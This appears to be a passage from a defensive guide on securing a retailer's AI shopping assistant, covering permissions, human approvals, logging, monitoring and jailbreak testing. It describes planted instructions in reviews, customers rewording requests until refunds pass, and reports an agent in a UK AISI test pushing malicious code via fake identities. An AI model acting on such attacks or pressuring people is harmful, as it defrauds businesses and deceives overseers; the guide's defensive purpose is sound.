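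In another of the six agencies' hypothetical cases, an agent sorts customer support tickets. The organisation adds another company's scheduling tool without reviewing its permissions, and an attacker takes control of the tool. The agent checked its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on that result, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check for each request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The case shows why the payment system has to repeat its four checks for every refund, even within one conversation.

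Once the assistant has read a review or an email, the retailer's software can also block refunds and address changes until the customer presses a confirmation button on an ordinary web page. This adds one click for an honest customer and stops planted instructions from making these changes without the customer's approval. The button doesn't help against jailbreaks, because a customer who is trying to cheat will press it. Limiting the number of actions per conversation helps against both planted instructions and jailbreaks, since few honest customers need more than two or three.

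*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, starts from the premise that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system when connected. Errors can grow as they pass from one agent to the next, and when the agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation's controls cover all of them. A shop will face this problem when customers send their own AI agents to buy pans or ask for refunds. It can't inspect those agents, but it can limit each one to the access the customer's login allows.

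### What national agencies recommend for agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC wants organisations to begin by deciding how much autonomy the system needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes a range from agents that only suggest actions to agents that act entirely alone, with stronger controls as the agent gets more freedom.

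The NCSC also advises organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. Each agent should have its own identity, and credentials that cover only its task and expire soon afterwards where possible. Higher-risk agents should run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that blocks connections the operator has not approved. A named person should be responsible for each agent, and the organisation must be able to stop it immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier advice from the agency that an organisation that can't understand, monitor or contain an agent isn't ready to deploy it.

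The six agencies' guidance from May has far more detail, and some of it suits a power station better than a kitchen shop. Few small retailers will make an agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. Other recommendations would cost the shop very little:

- The designer or operator decides which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in it.
- The agent can't change its own permissions or edit its logs.
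- When it is uncertain, it stops and passes the case to a person.
- It starts with few permissions and gets more as experience justifies them.

The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and requiring several agents to agree on actions of moderate importance. Deployers should use these checks in addition to fixed limits, because malicious text that works on one model may also work on another.

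NIST offers less so far to organisations that deploy agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last in NIST's planned series of control overlays. That volume will cover two use cases, one where a single agent acts alone and one where several agents coordinate their actions. ExecutiveGov cites an example from NIST's concept paper, an office assistant that creates calendar entries. Neither use case has controls yet. In a separate concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking how organisations might identify agents.

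A deployer does not need to wait for the overlay. NIST's general catalogue already includes access enforcement, process isolation and fail-safe procedures, all of which NIST proposes to add to its overlay for predictive AI. The retailer's four refund checks are a form of access enforcement. In a blog post on agent identity, NIST notes that organisations can already issue credentials restricted to a particular task and service, yet many still grant broad access by job role. Working out what each agent needs takes more effort than copying an employee's permissions.

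### Approvals that people stop reading

All of this guidance relies on people to approve or oversee the riskiest actions, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them. Pan (2026), a software blogger, reports Anthropic's finding that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic described the result as approval fatigue. The percentage alone isn't enough to conclude that users are careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

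Response times are better evidence. *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads* (Pan, 2026) recounts a large field study of security warnings, in which half of the Chrome users who clicked through a warning about an insecure connection did so in under two seconds. Hardly anyone could read and consider a warning that quickly. An employee who approves refunds may do better, because the employee is paid to check them, while the Chrome users wanted to reach a website.

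People react only slightly when an agent visibly makes a mistake. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study in which a simulated assistant asked participants for access to their data. About 95% allowed automatic sharing at least once. When the assistant asked for data it didn't need, the share of users who chose "share always" fell from roughly 83% to 74%.

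Human review can work, however. UK AISI reports that an agent in one of its tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. This is a single case, and the maintainer knew the project and could see the code. An employee shown only a box that reads "Approve refund?" has neither that background knowledge nor the details of the request.

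The retailer shouldn't ask staff to approve every refund. Suppose customers request 4,000 refunds a month through the assistant, and five of these requests result from successful attacks. A reviewer who approved all 4,000 without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time, and so would have little reason to read them. Careful reviews, at three minutes each, would take 200 hours a month. If staff review only the 200 requests above €100, the work falls to ten hours a month, or about ten requests each working day.

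Most of the improper refunds would then escape review, since they average €40. The retailer has already decided to accept that loss, about €200 a month, and reserves staff review for cases that could cost more. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* similarly recommends keeping human approval for rare, high-impact steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners propose classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility.

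Deployers can partly control how reversible an action is. If the retailer waits a day before sending a refund to the bank, staff can cancel it when something looks wrong, and fewer refunds need approval beforehand. Honest customers get their money a day later, which most will accept for a pan but perhaps not for a €900 oven.

For the approvals that remain, reviewers should see facts the attacker can't alter. A jailbroken assistant may write a persuasive summary of why the customer deserves €400, so the screen should show the courier's delivery record and the customer's refund history first, with the full conversation a click away. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The retailer can also insert a few made-up improper requests each month and count how many its staff catch. If staff approve half of them, the approval step is not a reliable safeguard.

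### Whether narrow permissions make an agent useless

People buy agents to handle tasks that nobody planned in detail, but an agent with few permissions has to hand many of those tasks back. Employees may then give it their own passwords to get the work done, which is worse than broad access that the security team knows about. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes heads of security facing this problem with agents that have too many privileges.

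The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Read literally, this would rule out the retailer's assistant, which handles money and home addresses. But a task's risk depends partly on the agent's permissions. An agent that can refund any sum to any card is dangerous, while one that can refund only up to €100 to the card that paid has authority close to what shops already give junior staff. The output rule that hides full addresses lowers the risk further.

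Narrow permissions make this assistant only slightly less useful. Honest customers ask about their own orders, so they don't need it to open other people's. The €100 limit sends 200 of the 4,000 refund requests to staff, and the assistant still handles the other 95%.

The objection is stronger for an agent whose usefulness comes from working across many systems. The retailer might want one that compares suppliers' invoices with contracts and emails, then pays whatever is due. It would need access to all three. In a hypothetical example from the joint guidance, an attacker uses a procurement agent with this kind of access to change contracts and approve payments. A reasonable compromise is to let such an agent read widely but write almost nothing. It can prepare the payments, and a person in accounts can release them. This loses some speed but keeps most of the benefit, since finding the discrepancies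 is the slow part. Text planted in one email could still lead the agent to disclose what it found in another, so it shouldn't be able to send messages outside the company.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need permission controls but that conventional ones suit them badly. They propose automating permissions based on the factors that influence users' decisions. This could spare people many permission requests about their own data, but it is less suitable for refunds, because the user whose preferences the system learns may be the attacker.

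Deployers can also check whether their limits block legitimate requests. The retailer's software can log every action it refuses the assistant, and the owner can review the log each month. If 300 honest customers asked to change a delivery slot and the assistant couldn't do it, that permission is probably worth adding, with its own check in the delivery system. If nobody needed the assistant to send an email, the retailer can leave that tool switched off.

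## Logging and monitoring

The retailer's payment system will reject a €5,000 refund but will pay an improper refund of €85. To find that refund later and work out whether a jailbreak caused it, the retailer needs a record of what the customer wrote, what the assistant read and what it did.

### What a log entry has to hold

An investigator should be able to follow an exchange from the customer's message to the payment without asking anyone what happened. The table shows an invented log entry from the retailer's assistant.

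| Field | Invented entry | Why the retailer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 November, 21:42:07 | To match the entry with payment and courier records |
| User and session | Customer C-20881, session 5, message 4 | To find the same customer's other conversations |
| Model version | Provider's release of 12 October | A jailbreak may work on only one version |
| Filter versions | Input filter 7, output filter 5 | To know which checks ran |
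| Deployer's instructions | Version 31 | To look up the refund rules the assistant had that evening |
| Input | Fourth claim that a pan never arrived, with full text | If there was a jailbreak, this is where it is |
| Retrieved material | Order record, with delivery on 11 November; no reviews or web pages | To check for planted instructions |
| Output | Promise of an €85 refund, with full text | To know what the customer received |
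| Tool calls | Order look-up; request to refund €85 | To know what the assistant tried to do |
| Filter scores | Input 0.64, output 0.12; both filters block at 0.70 | To spot near misses |
| Action taken | Filters allowed the reply; payment system paid €85 | To know what actually happened |

This entry helps rule out some explanations other than a jailbreak by the customer, but it doesn't prove that one occurred. The assistant read no reviews or web pages in this exchange, so planted instructions are unlikely. It also requested the refund despite having the delivery record. If the earlier entries show that it refused the request three times and agreed when the customer worded it a fourth way, a jailbreak is more likely than a plain mistake. The payment records alone would show only a routine €85 refund to the card used for the purchase.

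The retailer can store each version of its instructions once and put only the version number in the log entry. The log needs a full copy of any review or web page as the assistant read it, because its author can later edit or delete it. Resending the customer's message to the assistant is a poor substitute for a log, because models can answer the same message differently each time and the provider may have changed the model since.

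Published advice differs on whether to keep the text of conversations. For chatbots, Sotiropoulos recommends logging details such as timestamps, session identifiers and response times, but not full prompts or responses unless the organisation anonymises them or explicitly needs them for troubleshooting. HITRUST, a certification body for information security, includes the logging of inputs and outputs in the requirements for its AI security certificate. A deployer that wants to investigate jailbreaks needs the text, because timestamps show when a user sent messages but not how the user got past the assistant's safeguards. The text may contain personal data, which is a good reason to store it separately from other logs and delete it sooner.

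### Finding patterns across conversations

Most filters judge one message or one conversation at a time. Monitoring software can compare thousands and find attacks in which no single message looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples of risks that may become clear only across several interactions, including people who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent, part of an operation against roughly 50 organisations, delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

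The retailer can begin with four signals, all of which also have innocent explanations:

| Signal | What the software counts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated refusals | Refusals and filter alerts per account each month | The filter handles the customer's language badly |
| Near-identical requests | Messages with almost the same meaning within a day | A courier has lost a van full of parcels |
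| Linked accounts | Accounts that share a card, device or delivery address | A family or a shared house |
| Unusual tool use | Refunds and order look-ups per conversation | A customer is sorting out a dozen wedding presents |

Repeated refusals are the easiest to count. Suppose the retailer's 200,000 monthly conversations come from 50,000 customers with four conversations each, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. (All the retailer's figures are illustrative.) If false alerts were independent, an honest customer would have about a four in a million chance of getting three or more in a month, so the retailer would see about one such customer every five months. In practice it will see more, because the same honest customers tend to set off false alerts repeatedly. The retailer should want to find these customers as well as the attackers.

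Software can detect reworded versions of the same request, even when they have few words in common, by converting each message into a list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists. A burst of similar messages from one account suggests that someone is searching for a wording that works. If the burst comes from many accounts, someone may have posted a working jailbreak online, or customers may be reporting a real problem, such as a courier losing a van. Checking the delivery records should show which explanation is right.

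A finished jailbreak may work the first time, without any refusals or repeated requests. Unusual tool use is then the better signal. The retailer could list every refund for a missing parcel that the courier recorded as delivered. The €85 refund would appear on that list without any analysis of the conversation, but so would refunds to some honest customers whose courier left the parcel at the wrong door.

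Sotiropoulos also suggests an alert when the number of failed queries exceeds a threshold, and regular checks for trends in how often the chatbot transfers customers to staff. A sudden rise in failures may come from an attack or from a badly written instruction, which also needs fixing.

Employees who read conversations at random will find very few of the attacks that the filter misses. In the retailer's example, the filter misses about five hostile conversations a month, among 197,906 that raise no alert. An employee who reads 200 of these has a 0.5% chance of finding one. To have a 50% chance, the employee would have to read about 25,600, which would take nearly 1,300 hours at three minutes each.

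A random sample is much better at detecting a widespread failure than a rare one. If a new trick that the filter can't recognise appeared in 2% of conversations, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one example. The retailer can therefore keep its random sample small and spend the rest of its reading time on conversations that ended in a refund or ran unusually long.

### Who reads 2,094 alerts

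The retailer's filter raises 2,094 alerts a month, of which 95 are real attacks. At three minutes each, reading them all takes about 105 hours, or roughly 70% of a full-time job. If an hour of staff time costs €30, that is about €3,100 a month, while the filter could save at most €190 in improper refunds. Staff would spend 66 minutes reading alerts for every real attack they found, and most of those attacks would have failed anyway.

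The retailer can cut this work by grouping the alerts, ranking the groups and sampling those at the bottom.

| Approach | Items to read | Hours a month | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 2,094 alerts | 105 | Attacks that a tired reader skims past |
| Group alerts by account and similar wording, and read one from each group | 900 groups | 45 | An attack grouped with harmless messages that resemble it |
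| Rank the groups and read the top 150 | 150 groups | 7.5 | Harms that the ranking ignores |
| Also read a random 50 of the other 750 | 50 groups | 2.5 | Most individual attacks among the 750 |

The last two rows total ten hours a month, or about half an hour each working day. This assumes that a group takes no longer to read than a single alert, which is optimistic for the largest groups.

How the retailer ranks groups of alerts matters more than the exact numbers. The filter's score is a poor basis for ranking, because a skilled attacker words the message to keep that score low. The retailer should instead put a group near the top if money moved, if the answer contained personal data, or if several linked accounts were involved. This ranking still has a serious gap. A fraudster who gets the assistant to write a convincing message to a victim uses no tools and sees nobody's data, so the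 group of alerts would go to the bottom. The retailer can reduce the gap by also moving a group up when its output filter detects signs of fraud or abuse.

The random sample checks the ranking. If ten of the 750 low-ranked groups were real attacks, a sample of 50 would have about an even chance of including at least one. When a reader finds one, the retailer should ask why it ranked so low and change the rule.

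A language model could save more time by summarising each group, but it would read the attackers' text, which may include instructions meant to mislead it. It should therefore have no tools and no power to close an alert by itself.

Half an hour of monitoring a day also leaves nights and weekends uncovered. A few alerts, such as refunds reaching the daily ceiling, should go straight to the phone of whoever is on duty. IAPP argues that deployers of high-risk systems need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in and a route for escalating cases, and that an organisational chart does not amount to oversight. The kitchen shop could set all of this out in a few lines.

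Providers' newer monitoring systems will add to the alerts that customers have to review. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the provider's software flags possible misuse, and the customer's own staff investigate it. For a regulated firm's security team, this means "the alert queue is now yours to staff", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

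### How long to keep conversations

A full log contains home addresses, complaints and anything else customers type. After a year the retailer would hold 2.4 million conversations, and a thief who copied the log would get them all. Old conversations are sometimes useful in an investigation, but each extra month of storage adds to what a leak would expose.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's site, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, though other laws, particularly data protection law, can override this. Providers have a matching duty for the logs they control, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The provider and deployer of a hosted system may therefore each have to keep their own part of the record. The six-month rule will not apply to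 the kitchen assistant, which isn't a high-risk system.

Data protection law, by contrast, limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows storage only for as long as the purpose requires, though it sets no general number of days. A retailer would find it hard to justify keeping every conversation for years in case one proved useful. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data, which normally includes their chats.

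The retailer can reconcile these demands by keeping different parts of an entry for different periods. It could keep times, version numbers, filter scores and tool calls for a year, the period in Sotiropoulos's chatbot example. It could delete the text of conversations after 90 days, unless they are under investigation. This leaves time for most complaints to arrive, and the retailer would hold the text of about 600,000 conversations at a time instead of 2.4 million. The year-long records still count as personal data if the retailer can match a customer code to a name, so they need protection too.

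Redaction reduces the risk further. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes details such as names and bank account numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Its weights are public, so a deployer can run it without sending customers' text to another company.

But redaction can destroy evidence. If the assistant gave a customer someone else's address and the software replaced it with "[address]", the log would look the same as if the assistant had given the customer their own. The retailer can avoid this by comparing the address with the customer's account before redacting it, and recording "address, not this customer's" if they don't match. Redaction software will also miss some details, especially in misspelt or mixed-language messages, so the retailer still has to restrict access to the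 redacted text.

Few employees need to read the logged conversations. The logs contain customers' private details and successful attacks that an employee could reuse. The retailer could let two named people read the text and give everyone else only the counts. It should also record who opened which conversation and store that record where those two people can't edit it.

### The 30 days that Anthropic keeps

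The retailer's own deletion schedule doesn't cover the copy that a provider may hold. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its most capable models, including Fable 5 and its successors, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. The change affected organisations that previously had zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after processing a request. Existing terms still apply to other Claude models.

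By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, for instance when an automated system flags it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged the content or the law requires the data to be kept longer.

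Many businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, particularly in regulated industries. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum. Eligible customers can temporarily use zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal business applications, which may not include a public shopping assistant. The company's response was therefore narrower than the headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests.

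The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. It lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software analyses it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the software looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks, and for signs of stolen credentials. Refund fraud isn't among the examples given there, so the retailer would still need to monitor for that itself.

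Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day rule with Private Safety Processing, a system that OpenAI was then testing with early customers. The system automatically checks across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. As an exception to "zero retention", OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

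A retailer using a model with 30-day retention should tell customers about the retention and check that its other contracts allow it. Retention settings can also cause trouble during an upgrade. If an account on Amazon's Bedrock service forbids retention and a request goes to a model that requires it, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error, according to AWS's *Data retention*. A developer who changes the setting to get the assistant working again may not realise that this is also a decision about customers' privacy.

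### Records that only the provider holds

A deployer can record everything that enters and leaves a hosted model, but only the provider has the full scores from its classifiers and the model's internal activity. For a chatbot built on someone else's model, Sotiropoulos accepts that the deployer will not monitor internal states. The provider can also see whether the same trick has appeared at other companies. With that information, the deployer could distinguish a local problem from a universal jailbreak.

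Providers' alerts are of limited use without the deployer's own logs. Anthropic's new system creates a "Safety Case" for each potential threat, which Pogorelec notes contains no prompts or responses. Customers can feed these cases into their existing security software, but someone still has to find the conversation in the customer's logs. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts and enforcement decisions with information from their own systems. It lets them share relevant records if they appeal, so a retailer that had deleted its logs would have little to show OpenAI to contest a suspension.

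A contract with the provider, or with the company that sells a finished chatbot, should therefore secure:

- an identifier for each request, which both companies record, so that they can find the same exchange;
- the category and time of every block or alert, and the reason where the provider can give it;
- notice of changes to the model, with dates, and to the classifiers where possible;
- how long the provider keeps conversations, where it stores them and who may read them;
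- a way to preserve records when the deployer reports an incident;
- an export of the deployer's logs if the contract ends.

The clause on preserving records is easy to overlook. If the retailer discovers a jailbreak on day 25 of a 30-day retention period, the provider will delete its copy of the records in five days. Anthropic makes exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties, but doesn't list a customer's own investigation as one. The retailer should agree with the provider in advance whom to ask to preserve the records and how quickly the provider will act.

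A small shop will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. It can still save request identifiers and the reasons for any blocks as they arrive, and copy the relevant conversations as soon as it suspects a jailbreak.

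## Testing the deployed system

Before launch, the retailer should test how often attempts to misuse its assistant succeed. The UK Code requires this test but sets no pass mark. The provider's published results can't replace it, because the provider tested a different system.

### Why a provider's results don't carry over

Providers usually test a model without the deployer's instructions, documents and tools, each of which can change how often the model refuses. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), a small open model for security work passed only 54.25% of a safety test when it had no instructions, but did well once its developers added safety instructions. A deployer that replaces such instructions with its own, for example about products and refunds, may lose part of that protection.

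Many assistants also look up relevant text before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) tested eleven models with and without retrieval. Eight behaved markedly differently, with large increases in unsafe answers when retrieval was on. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) notes that this happened even when the documents were harmless, possibly because a long passage related to the harmful request puts the model in a situation its safety training didn't cover. The kitchen assistant retrieves product descriptions, order records or reviews in most of its conversations.

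The deployed system can also be safer than the model alone, because the retailer's filters and payment checks stop some attacks that the model lets through. Two systems built on the same model can have very different weaknesses. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends assessing the model, the application and its authority together.

### A test plan

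A deployer can start from IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency that draws on tests by more than 30 companies. It covers five common risks, including data leakage and adversarial prompts, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. For jailbreaks, the retailer's plan could fit in one table. (The figures are illustrative.)

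| Part of the plan | The retailer's choice |
|---|---|
| Prohibited outcomes | One for each harm scenario in the risk assessment |
| Test set | 300 attempts at each serious outcome, and 300 honest requests |
| Judge | Payment and order records for actions; a person for text |
| Pass mark | No leaked addresses; under 10% success for improper refunds; at most six honest requests refused |
| Retest | After any change to the model, instructions, filters or tools |
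| Safe handling | A copy of the system with invented customers; restricted access to attacks that worked |

A prohibited outcome should be an event that somebody can check, such as "the assistant requests a refund for a pan that the courier delivered". The retailer should also record whether the payment system then paid it. WASP, a test for web agents, similarly distinguishes between diverting an agent from its task and completing the attacker's goal.

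Limits outside the model need their own test. A developer can bypass the assistant and test each of the payment system's four refund checks with a request that should fail it, such as a refund to a new card. Fixed rules give the same result every time, so these four requests show more about the refund limits than hundreds of chats would.

For the chats, the retailer can write each harmful goal both as a plain request and in several disguised forms. If the plain request works, the problem is the instructions, not the disguise. The retailer should place some attempts in product reviews and write some in each language its customers use. It should also include honest requests that resemble the attacks, such as a complaint from a customer whose pan really is missing. Without them, an assistant that refused everybody would pass. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends including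 realistic samples from actual use, which the retailer can take from its logs after removing personal details.

The owner should set the pass mark before seeing any results. The mark for refunds follows from the risk assessment. In this example, the owner will tolerate losing at most €400 a month. With 100 hostile conversations a month and €40 lost per successful attack, the pass mark is a success rate of no more than 10%.

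*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also explains why a system needs retesting after even small edits to its instructions. These edits can affect unrelated behaviour, and if the old tests aren't repeated, nobody notices until users complain. For example, a new sentence telling the assistant to be more sympathetic about late parcels could easily make it more generous with refunds.

Testing can also cause harm. After the UK AISI incident in which an agent put pressure on a real software maintainer, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including tighter internet access and monitoring of tests while they run. In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends limited permissions,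 short-lived credentials and a rehearsed emergency shutdown. This guidance is for people testing AI's cyber security capabilities, but a shop can apply the same precautions cheaply by disconnecting the test copy from real payments, real email and the open internet.

The retailer should also get the provider's written permission, because some providers' terms prohibit adversarial testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that sending harmful requests to commercial models often led to account suspensions. If the retailer's main account were suspended, its customers would lose the assistant. Any attack that succeeds in the test is a working jailbreak, so the retailer should let only a few people read it and have them report it to the provider through an agreed channel.

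### What a clean result proves

If none of the 300 attempts to get another customer's address succeeds, the measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a true rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The test makes rates above 1% implausible, but it can't rule out lower rates. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. After *n* attempts without a success, this bound is roughly 3/*n*.

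If the true success rate of jailbreak attempts is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The retailer expects 100 hostile conversations a month, so even if no jailbreak succeeded in testing, it could have a better than even chance of a successful one in the first month.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
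|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, so the last column is close to a worst case. But the retailer couldn't afford enough test chats to establish that a €200,000 leak of customer records is acceptably unlikely. To prevent that leak, it has to rely on an order tool that can't open other people's records.

When some attempts succeed, the test gives a range for the success rate. Fifteen successes in 300 attempts give a rate of 5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 8%, all of it below the retailer's 10% mark. Three successes in 50 attempts give a range of about 2% to 16%, which extends to both sides of 10%, so the retailer still wouldn't know whether the assistant had passed.

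These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If an employee writes 30 attempts and software rewords each one ten times, the retailer has 300 attempts, but perhaps not many more than 30 are independent. The upper bound is then closer to 10% than 1%.

The bound also applies only to attackers who are about as skilled as the testers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models, and 500 combinations guided by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but UK AISI has jailbroken that model within hours.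 Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

### Two public tests of models

MLCommons, a group of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, published its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight open-weight models responded to 264 harmful requests, put to them first plainly and then using known attacks. There were 24 requests on each of eleven subjects, including violent crime, hate and privacy. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% across the eleven attacks that counted towards the results.

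The models differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. The three smaller ones got worse by about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those three resisted the attacks, didn't understand the disguised requests, or gave answers that the judge didn't understand.

Results for plain requests were a poor guide to results under attack. Models gave unsafe answers to only 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime, the lowest rate for any subject, but to 16.67% under attack, the largest increase. A deployer that tries a few shocking questions and sees them all refused has learned little about jailbreaks. The benchmark covers only single text messages to models without tools, so it doesn't measure how easily a customer could persuade an assistant to give a refund over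 several messages.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models, the newest of which is Fable 5.1, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. An automated attacker pursued 7,826 harmful intents (harmful things someone might want a model to do) in ten categories. An attempt counted as a success only if a first scorer flagged the answer as harmful and at least four of five models from different companies agreed. All three models faced two of the four kinds of attack in full, which came to 15,652 attempts per model.

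| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all intents | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Success rate, cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Success rate if all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

A retailer that moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and relied on its old test results would have missed a large increase in the category that includes fraud. Which model is best also depends on the use. Opus 4.8 did better than Fable 5.1 on crime and economic harm but much worse on cybersecurity.

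The size of the increase is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and hasn't rerun the Fable 5 tests with it. He defends the direction of the change more firmly than its size. Fable 5 also gave no answer to almost half the attempts. Among the attempts that got an answer, one kind of attack succeeded at fairly similar rates against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (9.7% and 12.1%), but the other kind succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 (9.5%) than against Fable 5 (0.7%).

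The 8.19% is a rate per attempt, not per message, because one attempt in this study could be a whole series of messages. It is not comparable with the 18.65% from MLCommons because the requests, attacks and judges all differ. Franco didn't include the filters and monitoring that a deployer might add, and these should lower the rates in practice. But the five judges saw only answers that the first scorer had flagged, so the study missed any success that the scorer overlooked.

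### When the judge is wrong

Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The answers that people labelled were presumably much harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark. If the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers across the whole benchmark, it would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, but the benchmark's overall rates are 11.08% and 18.65%.

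On answers that hard, most of the successes a deployer counts could be errors. Suppose the retailer makes 300 attempts to get fraudulent or abusive text from its assistant, and 15 succeed. A judge with those error rates would flag about 13 of the real successes and 108 harmless answers. The retailer would report a success rate of 40% when the true rate was 5%.

Estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely because researchers test them on different material. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), one general-purpose model agreed with the majority of three human experts 98.3% of the time, on answers drawn at random from each type of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels and found four specialised judges little better than chance. Those judges were older models, and the paper tested them only on answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most obvious refusals. A deployer's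 own test will contain many obvious refusals, so its judge should do better than chance overall, but judges are weakest on the borderline answers that decide the result.

Adding judges helps less than it might seem, because they can share the same error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. Franco's five judges often disagreed. The strictest confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%, so in a study with only one judge, the choice of judge could have tripled the reported rate.

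In a test the size of the retailer's, a person can read all 300 answers in 15 hours, at three minutes each. The reader has to read each answer to the end, because about a fifth of the confirmed successes in a small sample that Franco read began with a refusal or a warning but still gave the harmful content. In larger tests, an automated judge can sort the answers first, and a person can then check everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. Improper refunds don't need a judge, because the payment records show whether the assistant requested one.

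### Benchmarks that reward passing the test

Critics of fixed benchmarks object that if the prompts are public, a provider can train its model to refuse them without making it any harder to jailbreak in other ways. Maple and colleagues cite research which found that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately, and they keep their own attacks and the details of their judge secret. However, their 264 underlying requests came from a public practice set, which they plan to replace with a private one.

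Even when a test is kept secret, a provider can raise its score by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests in disguise. This may be a reasonable defence, since few honest customers disguise their questions. But the higher score doesn't show that the model recognises harm, and an attack that looks like an ordinary complaint would still get through.

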